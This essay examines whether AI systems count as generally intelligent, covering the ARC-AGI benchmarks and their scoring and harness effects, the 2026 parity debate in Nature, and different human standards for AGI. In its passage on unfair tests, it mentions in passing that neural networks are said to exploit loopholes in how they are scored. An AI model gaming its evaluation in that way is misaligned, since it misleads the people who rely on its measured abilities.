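Chollet thinks human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and he compares it to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at many sports, and human bodies, which evolved for the savanna, can also swim, climb mountains and play basketball. But they can't survive on Venus or in most of the universe. He thinks the mind is likewise far more adaptable than its original environment required but unsuited to most conceivable problems.

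His best example is a route-planning puzzle. People are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route that visits a few points on a map. When they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and effectively unable to do it in four.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument lacked an example of a simply structured task that people can't do well, and finding the longest route comes close. But anyone could learn the farthest-point rule in a minute, so the result shows that people start out poor at the task more than that they can't learn it. Tasks involving four-dimensional shapes are a better candidate, although mathematicians deal with these shapes through algebra.

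Chollet concludes that we should test AI systems on the range of tasks people can learn, because that is the only range we know how to judge. He does not dismiss general intelligence as a useless idea.

### An ARC puzzle

His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now known as ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids, up to 30 cells wide and 30 high. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and the matching output, then a new input for which the solver has to draw the output from scratch. In one of Chollet's puzzles, the solver has to complete a symmetrical pattern. Here is a tiny invented version with one example, in which digits stand for colours:

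```
Example input    Example output    Test input
3 1 1 3          3 1 1 3           6 2 2 6
1 4 4 1          1 4 4 1           0 0 5 2
1 4 0 0          1 4 4 1           0 0 5 2
3 1 0 0          3 1 1 3           6 2 2 6
```

The zeros in the example become other colours in the output, so they probably mark a missing piece. A solver might notice that the bottom half of the output mirrors the top half, and fill any gap by copying from the opposite half. That rule works in the example but not in the test, where the gap covers both the second and third rows. The solver has to see that the pattern is also mirrored from left to right, which makes both middle rows 2 5 5 2. This small step beyond the example is what Chollet means by generalisation difficulty.

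Chollet tried to limit the puzzles to inherited core knowledge, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, but the format still favours test-takers who can see the grid. A person sees coloured squares and notices any symmetry almost at once, while a language model usually gets the grid as a list of digits. If the grid is 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are 30 digits apart in that list.

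In November 2025 Keya Hu and colleagues at MIT treated the puzzles as pictures instead. They trained a small vision network (18 million parameters, no language) on ARC data alone, then briefly on each new puzzle's examples. A combination of such networks solved 60.4% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, close to the average for people. Much of this success came from built-in assumptions about images, such as that a shape stays the same when it moves or gets bigger. ARC therefore seems to test human visual priors, at least in part. Shuffling the cells of every grid in the same way would preserve the puzzles' logic, but people would probably do very badly on them.

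### ARC-AGI-2 and what 100% means

AI systems' scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Then developers began training models on each puzzle's examples during the test, and built models that reason at length before answering. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules.

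OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2025, and GPT-5.2 had reached 52.9% by the end of that year. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90%, according to the blogger Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

The human score on ARC-AGI-2 depends on whether we measure the average person or the whole group. The foundation tested more than 400 members of the public, who solved about 60% of the puzzles on average. It describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by people because at least two people solved each puzzle it kept. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* discusses why only two to five people out of nine might find the intended solution. If a different two people out of nine solved each puzzle, the group would score 100% and the average person 22%. Because the 100% is a group score, a single AI system should be compared with the 60%.

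That average may be a little low, because some people may have given up on the hard puzzles. Participants received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 per puzzle, and a typical puzzle takes about five minutes.

The foundation doubts that the rise in scores shows better learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does, although nobody had mentioned ARC or its colours. The model must have seen a lot of ARC data in training. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. In Chollet's terms, the developers raised the models' priors, so a higher score doesn't imply higher intelligence.

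### The games in ARC-AGI-3

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make this kind of preparation harder. It consists of 135 small games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys, which rules out much of the knowledge that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' experiment. The designers tried to make each game different. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. They also rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts.

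Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly rely on different ideas.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

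$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the person. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. If a model finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions, its score is

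$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3}{15} \times 0.25 = 0.10$$

so it gets 10% for a game in which it finished most of the levels.

To set the human standard, the foundation invited 486 members of the public to 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and it kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The value of $h$ is roughly the median among those who finished the level.

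The standard for each level excludes people who failed it. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried one game finished it, but only six of the twelve who tried another did. A typical person would score less than 100%, because some people get stuck and half of those who finish a level use at least the median number of actions. A LessWrong user, momom2, complains that the scoring guarantees a high human result and punishes anything slightly worse. This is a fair criticism of the headline comparison of 100% with under 1%, but it doesn't account for the early failures, since a model that often finished these games would have scored far more than 1% even if it was rather slow.

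Scores on the standard version of the test rose quickly in 2026:

| Model | When tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

(The 0.50% is from a revised version of the foundation's paper. At release, when the standard was the second-best of ten people, the top score was 0.37%, as reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.)

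### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. In the standard harness, the model loses its private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it wrote. A person in this position would often have to work out again what they had been trying to do.

The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for ordinary customers. It preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long conversation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even when its reasoning was switched off. There was little reasoning to preserve in that case, so most of the benefit probably came from a better record of the game so far.

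OpenAI had already reported the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, when similar settings produced a score of 38.3%, compared with the official 7.8%. Its announcement, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes a tripling, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8. The two scores may therefore come from different sets of games. If so, comparing the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% would also be unreliable.

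Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses made for the benchmark are not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The reason is clear from a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness whose strategies suited some games and were useless in others. Researchers at Duke University had built the harness while looking at three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

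The foundation also concluded from the 97.1% that models have no trouble perceiving the grids. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning in ARC-AGI-3. The Duke result doesn't settle this, because the harness let the model run its own code on earlier frames, and that code could have handled some of the perception.

The standard harness is useful for comparing models, since it is the same for all of them. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking. ARC Prize now reports both scores, and EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two for Astra on 28 October.

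### What the gains show

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra's notes may help explain its efficiency. It recorded the rules, positions and plans in a compact shorthand of its own, for example listing which control lengthened which part of a mechanism.

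This is strong evidence of learning from little experience within a game, but the action count excludes thinking, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The human players had about 20 minutes for each game and earned a $5 bonus for finishing it, regardless of how many actions they used. Many probably clicked to see what would happen instead of stopping to think.

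Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 a game. Paying a person who finished a game cost about $18, including a share of the attendance fee. More computation has raised some ARC scores. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when OpenAI gave it 172 times as much computing power. But extra reasoning made little difference to Astra's scores once it had a good record of the game. With the Provider Adapter, they ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9% across all six reasoning-effort settings.

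Training on similar games is harder to rule out. The format has been public since a preview in July 2025, and any developer can make similar games and train on them. After Opus 5's jump to 30.2%, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

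Nobody has published a similar check for Astra, so we don't know how much of its success would carry over to games in a different style. ARC-AGI-3 measures the experience in Chollet's formula quite well, by counting actions, but it can't measure the priors. Human players have handled objects since childhood and perhaps played thousands of hours of video games, while Astra has had its pretraining and an unknown number of practice games. Matching people's action counts therefore doesn't show that Astra acquires skills as efficiently as they do, by Chollet's definition.

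The result shows that Astra can quickly work out a game that is new to it, wherever that ability came from. An employer would value the same ability in a new clerk, whether or not it came from working in similar offices. But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end and, unlike office work, they never surprise a player who has understood them.

### Games from the shops

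Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, and his colleagues were much more pessimistic in 2026. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that an LLM facing a game it hasn't seen will meet "almost certain failure". They propose that a general game player should be able to win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on them and in about as much playing time as a person needs.

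NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises an argument about the limits of the main kinds of game-playing AI. Systems trained by reinforcement learning master one game but can fail when someone changes its colours or moves objects on the screen. Programs that plan ahead, as in chess, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models have learned mostly from text rather than sequences of moves, and their successes in well-known games often depend on software written for that game.

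*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Togelius's own group, tested language models on a large collection of simple arcade-style games. The games are written in a game-description language, so researchers can keep adding new ones that no model has practised. In NYU Tandon's interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said of the models, "They absolutely suck. All of them."

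Popular Science also reports that a reinforcement learning agent may need 4 million actions, or 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually work out a new one in under 10 hours. This comparison seems to mix different games, since the 4 million figure matches Dubey and colleagues' agent, and people needed far less than 10 hours for that game. The performance of a 2018 agent is also weak evidence about language models in 2026.

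Results from AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds that Archana Warrier and colleagues published in October 2025, also support Togelius. Players first explored a world with no goal or score, then had to predict a hidden part of a scene, reach a target, or notice when the rules had changed. Because these tasks came after the exploration, players had to learn how the world worked instead of only how to win. The 517 human participants did better than the three leading models tested, and more computing power helped the models in only some worlds.

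After Astra's results, the claim that language models almost certainly fail at new games is out of date, at least for short puzzles in which nothing happens until the player moves. The private games were new to Astra, and it finished nearly all of them with general-purpose settings and no software written for each game, which answers one of Togelius's main objections. The results of AutumnBench and GVGAI-LLM may be out of date too, since they come from models that would have scored about 1% or less on ARC-AGI-3.

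The popular commercial games in his proposed test can take tens of hours, while a typical attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasts seven or eight minutes. They may also require quick reactions, three-dimensional movement and cooperation with other players, and their goals can be vague. GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed, but that game dates from 2004 and many guides to it are available online. Google DeepMind's SIMA agents play commercial 3D games, including some they haven't trained on, but in August the company was still writing about what a general gaming agent "could" do (Google DeepMind, 2026).

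A long game also requires a player to remember in the thirtieth hour what it learned in the first. Astra's score fell from 99.9% to 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes for a few minutes of play. A better harness solved that problem for short games, but a game lasting weeks would test the same weakness that makes it hard for current systems to learn an office's routine.

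## What the comparison implies for claims that AI is general

GPT-6 Astra can work out a new game about as efficiently as a person, but deployed models still struggle to learn an office's routine. Whether such a system counts as generally intelligent depends partly on what we would accept from a person. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks based the parity argument on this idea in a commentary in *Nature* in February 2026, when the best models were much weaker than Astra.

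Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already reached the same conclusion in October 2023. They argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models had the key property of generality, much as the ENIAC of 1945 was already a general-purpose computer. GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, scores only 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of human abilities.

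### The parity argument

Johnson's account and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the commentary at length, give the argument in roughly this form:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. What makes them general is breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, together with strong performance in each.
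3. People still count as general although they make mistakes, know little about most fields and can't do everything that other minds can, so limits like these shouldn't disqualify a machine.
4. Current language models have enough breadth and depth by this standard, so they have general intelligence too.

Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence for the last step into three levels: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, and revolutionary discovery. They think that leading models have reached the first two levels and that hardly any person reaches the third.

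Arguments that AI is general because it resembles people depend on the undefended assumption that people are general. Goldfeder and colleagues reject that assumption, but rejecting it doesn't support the claim that AI is less general than people. If a surgeon isn't general, a model that resembles her in the relevant ways isn't general either, and the two are still equal in that respect.

People who claim that AI is general are right that generality doesn't require perfection or knowledge of every field. But some limits of a language model may have no human equivalent. A surgeon who knows no contract law can take a course in it, whereas GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories and so lacked the means to fill such gaps.

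David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, answers that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't recall recent conversations, may still be generally intelligent. Henry Molaison is probably the best-known case of such memory loss. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could hardly form any lasting memories of facts or events. Two years later his IQ was 112. He also got better over three days at tracing a star in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising.

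Most people would call Molaison generally intelligent, so his case supports the claim that AI is as general as humans if "general" means performance breadth. But he had lost most of his learning breadth, so he could not have learned a clerk's job in a new office.

Chen and his colleagues reply to the complaint about sample efficiency by pointing out that a chess player who takes ten years to become a master plays as well as one who takes a year. But in a 40-year career, the slow learner could master four such games and the fast learner forty, so learning speed affects how many skills a person can acquire, even if it doesn't affect how good each skill is. Chen and his colleagues are right that nobody expects a person to learn instantly. But more than a third of American workers have jobs that people can learn within a month, so an employer who wants an AI system to learn a job in weeks is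 asking for something ordinary.

Chen and his colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body. They point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. The philosopher Daniel Story objects on Daily Nous that they started from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Some of those tasks involve movement, he argues, so they can't use that definition and then dismiss movement as a human peculiarity. They could fix this inconsistency by leaving physical tasks out of the definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Hawking could move normally until he was about 20, so his case shows that people can keep their intelligence after losing movement, but not that they could have developed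 it without a body.

The argument that AI is general mostly succeeds for breadth of performance, since no individual has the range that leading models show on Humanity's Last Exam and in freelance projects. The argument is more doubtful for depth, because the same models rarely finish a realistic legal assignment without a serious flaw.

### The reply in *Nature*

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short response in *Nature* and a longer version online. They accuse Chen and his colleagues of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They cite Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence as an example of the older meaning. The example is awkward because they also reject definitions that look only at behaviour, and Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on the rewards an agent collects. Two agents that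 always behaved alike would get the same score, whatever was going on inside them.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more narrowly that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The two can differ a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that apes presumably have general intelligence. Few people, though, would call a machine with an ape's abilities AGI.

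Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly object that good results on tests don't show that a system can cope outside them. Developers train models on material that resembles the tests, and models have answered medical questions correctly even after researchers removed key information. In a 2014 Turing test, a third of the judges mistook a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for a human. Its developers presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so its odd answers seemed excusable.

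The result that supports Chen and his colleagues' first level of evidence has a similar weakness. In a 2025 UC San Diego study, judges talked to a person and a model for five minutes, then said which they thought was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular character, but 36% of the time when it had simpler instructions.

The objection was stronger in February than it is now, because memorised answers can't explain Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3's private games.

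Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite as evidence Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, or output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. His estimate is a forecast based on earlier systems. Even an accurate measurement of productivity gains would depend on how quickly businesses change the way they work. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to gain much from electricity.

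The remaining objection is that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they hadn't seen before, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason about people. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. The researchers found this difference by observing behaviour, so it supports testing models in more situations, including ones where the right answer is "I don't know", more than it supports giving up behavioural tests.

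The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more careful version of the objection on Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any written test without being intelligent. If a model chooses among 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, so no real model could be such a table. Maudlin accepts this and says his point is conceptual. His other point, which matters more in practice, is that a quick look is enough to recognise an apple in a grocery unless we know that somebody has been making convincing imitations. We know that other people have brains like ours and learned much as we did, so a good answer from a person is evidence of many other abilities. *Performance and Competence* reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued that this inference doesn't work for machines.

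Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, also rejects the symmetry, arguing that we can't treat people and models as two black boxes. Our concept of intelligence comes from people, he says, while engineers designed the models to predict tokens and know the principles behind them. But we can know how a model was trained without knowing what it can do, just as we can know about natural selection without knowing that people can learn algebra. Bergen himself says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

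Chen and his colleagues therefore seem right to want one standard of generality for people and machines, but the same test score can be weaker evidence of generality in a machine than in a person. Aviation regulators, for example, require both pilots and autopilots to land safely but test them differently.

### One person, a workforce or the best specialists

Even people who agree that AI should be measured against human intelligence use very different standards. Chen and his colleagues compare a model with an individual. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) chose a person in the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. An AI system meets this standard if judges who are trying to expose it can't tell it from such a person.

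The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition. An AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It can cost at most five times as much as human labour. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the project's standard as matching top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks", and complains that nobody has defined "virtually".

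| Human standard | Used by | People who meet it |
|---|---|---|
| An individual person | Chen and colleagues | Nearly all adults |
| A top-5% person who can consult experts | Samotsvety | One in 20, with the experts' help |
| A 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute | Nobody |
| A top expert at virtually every cognitive task | AI Futures Project | Nobody |

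An outstanding lawyer might reach the institute's standard in law, but she would fail it in accounting, architecture and hundreds of other occupations. Only a large group of specialists could meet it in all of them, so a system that fails to do so could still be broader than any individual.

This affects how we should read forecasts. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel of AI experts when most panel members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, an even chance that it happens by 2050. Someone could accept that forecast and still believe current models are already as general as a person. FutureSearch compares forecasts using a looser definition, which requires AI to do "most" purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. A system could meet that definition but not the institute's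 if it fell short in a single occupation.

AI could reasonably be compared with people as a group. According to the University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, people's collective capacity is the foundation of their intelligence, whereas AI systems work in isolation. The claim about isolation is out of date, since 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 worked together on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But copies of one model share the same weaknesses, while 1,000 people usually know different things and can compensate for one another's weaknesses.

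The standard should depend on the question. An individual is the right comparison for deciding whether a system is general in the way a person is. A workforce is a better comparison for predicting how many jobs AI could do, and a hospital deciding whether to use a system to remove appendixes should compare it with a surgeon.

Choosing the individual still leaves the problem of how to weight different abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and they argue that any attempt to combine these into one score is arbitrary. The weights would not matter if one side were better at everything. At present, though, the model does better on examinations in many fields and the person does better at learning a job, so the answer depends on the weights.

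### Unfair tests of machines and people

Comparisons can also go wrong because humans and machines take different tests. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from psychology between competence, what someone knows, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they look longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know something about falling objects but lack the motor control to show it.

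Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak, but that might be only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so in the 1970s researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone recommends giving machines the constraints that people face, giving people the constraints that machines face, or adapting the task to each. He and Zhenglong Zhou took the second approach in a 2019 experiment. Image-recognition networks give some patterns of visual noise absurd-looking labels, such as "armadillo", but a network has to choose from a fixed list and can't answer "noise". When people had to guess which of a few labels the computer had picked, most did better than chance.

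Andrew Lampinen found a clear case of unequal testing in language research. Earlier work had concluded that language models were worse than people at nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are lost", where the verb has to agree with a distant noun. But the people had received instructions and substantial practice, while the models had been given only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' input, much less than the people's training, the best model did better than the people. It also handled sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences before practice.

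The same approach can help us interpret current results. Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 reflected a performance constraint, since a harness that kept a better record of the game removed the problem. So far, agents' difficulty with on-the-job learning looks more like Nim's difficulty with grammar, because giving them stored notes hasn't made up for their lack of memory.

Researchers can also overrate human ability. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. People, for example, exploit loopholes in the way they are scored, just as critics say neural networks do. Most people also fail Wason's card puzzle, though the same failure in a model might be taken as a sign that it cannot reason.

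Buckner also thinks that common sense underestimates how many examples people learn from. This is reasonable, but it can't explain every difference. By his own figures, the Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000. For the two to be equal, each of Lee's games would have to count as more than 2,000 of AlphaGo's.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which people take a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability but don't take its success as proof that it has one. Some asymmetry is justified when a model may have seen the answers, but even then some possible result should count as success.

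Other comparisons are unfair to people. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a study that compared ChatGPT's replies to 195 medical questions with those that doctors posted on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good, and 22% of the doctors'. But the doctors were volunteers answering strangers, and their replies averaged about 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT. The study shows that ChatGPT wrote better replies than busy people did in their spare time, but not how it compares with a doctor seeing a patient. People also get tired, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes, while an algorithm can repeat a test indefinitely.

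We can also overestimate a machine by assuming that it does a task the way we would. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, trained a network to tell whether an image contained a closed shape. People would usually follow the whole outline. But a network that could use only small patches of the image also did well, probably because local details such as loose line ends revealed the answer.

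### Jobs built around people

The LessWrong post *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* applies the idea of fair testing to the whole economy. For most of history only people could do the work, so societies divided it into jobs that suit people. When a language model does badly in one of these jobs, we shouldn't immediately conclude that it lacks some "core of generality". Once AI agents outnumber people, the most efficient jobs may suit the agents instead, and people's abilities may then look uneven.

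Most people can't keep a dozen appointments in their heads or reliably add a column of 50 figures, but offices have calendars and spreadsheets, so people rarely think of these as serious gaps. If an office expected every worker to read 1,000 pages before each meeting and forget everything afterwards, a language model would fit in well and people would seem badly impaired.

The post doesn't show that all unevenness comes from the way jobs are designed. When an office changes a form, the clerk soon learns the new one, even though it wasn't designed to suit her. The ability to cope with changes nobody planned for is useful under almost any division of work.

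A commenter objects that people can keep themselves and their civilisation going without language models, while the models depend on people. For example, people can build a one-gigawatt power station without AI, but AI systems couldn't build one without people, even if they had robots to do the physical work. The commenter calls this an objective gap in generality.

The writer answers that people are also very bad at surviving in the wild without knowledge and help from their society, as the deaths of the explorers Burke and Wills showed. The commenter replies that small groups do live without modern civilisation. Those groups rely on knowledge their ancestors built up over generations, so their survival is a collective achievement. The power station is also a test of groups, since no single engineer could build one.

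The writer's better answer is that people have had thousands of years to develop tools and institutions for themselves, but only about two years to do so for AI agents. A group of agents building a power station would mostly fail because they see poorly, make little use of new tools, don't make tools to save themselves repetitive work, and keep trying things that don't work. The writer thinks better software around the models could fix much of this, and Astra did better with a different harness, which gives the prediction some support. But two of those failures are in using and making tools, which is how people overcame their own weaknesses. If people have to design every aid that AI agents need, the agents' generality comes partly from those people.

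The writer accepts "some difference in generality" but expects it to look much less serious with better tools. The writer also thinks fast learning matters less if developers can train a system once for each task and then copy it. The commenter replies that the difference in generality would remain even if the economy worked perfectly well with it. That seems right for learning breadth, because a collection of trained copies can cover many jobs even if no copy can learn a new one.

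### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would avoid these disputes by dropping AGI as the field's goal. They say that a useful definition has to describe something possible, be consistent and allow researchers to measure progress, and that the best-known definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests. For example, they think Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is inconsistent because it calls human abilities general. They reject OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, because testing it would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

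They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement. An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. It doesn't have to be good at all these tasks at once. Taken literally, the definition is impossible to meet, because adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly and no system can do better than that. The paper's abstract limits the claim to important tasks, which is more sensible but makes the definition depend on what "important" means.

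Goldfeder and colleagues measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills, but they don't say whether to count hours, examples or computing power. The choice can reverse a comparison. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess in nine hours of training, whereas the players in Gobet and Campitelli's study needed about 11,000 hours on average to become masters. Measured in hours, AlphaZero adapted more than 1,000 times as fast. But it played tens of millions of games in those nine hours, far more than any person could play in a lifetime.

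Measuring speed alone also leaves out how much a system has already practised, which Chollet's formula tries to account for. Prior practice matters to a researcher who wants to predict how the system will handle an unfamiliar kind of work.

Measuring learning speed doesn't remove the need for a list of tasks either. The number of skills that a system might learn is as large as the number it might perform, so researchers would have to test a sample and decide how much each one counts. Goldfeder and colleagues leave this open. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible measures of usefulness and say that the choice hardly affects their argument. It could easily affect the results, as these invented learning times show:

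| | Bookkeeping | Caring for a frail relative |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 day | 300 days |
| System B | 30 days | 30 days |

If the two tasks count equally, A takes 150.5 days on average and B takes 30, so B is more adaptable. If we weight the tasks by wages, unpaid care may count for very little. If it gets 5% of the weight and the other task gets 95%, A's average falls to about 16 days and A is more adaptable.

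SAI is close to learning breadth, but it adds a superhuman standard of skill and a measure of speed. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition most resembles Chollet's, except that they won't call it general and don't want to use people as the benchmark. The superhuman standard makes SAI unsuitable for deciding whether an AI system is as general as a person, because every person would fail it. A surgeon can learn many jobs, for example, but she can't learn to outperform the best person at each of them.

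Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will always have an advantage, and that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. Training a network on several tasks can indeed make it worse at some of them. But their own definition requires a system that could learn either job. If one learning system can produce both an excellent protein-folder and an excellent laundry-folder, it has wide learning breadth even though each product is specialised. Most people would call that system general, so their remaining objection is only to the word "general".
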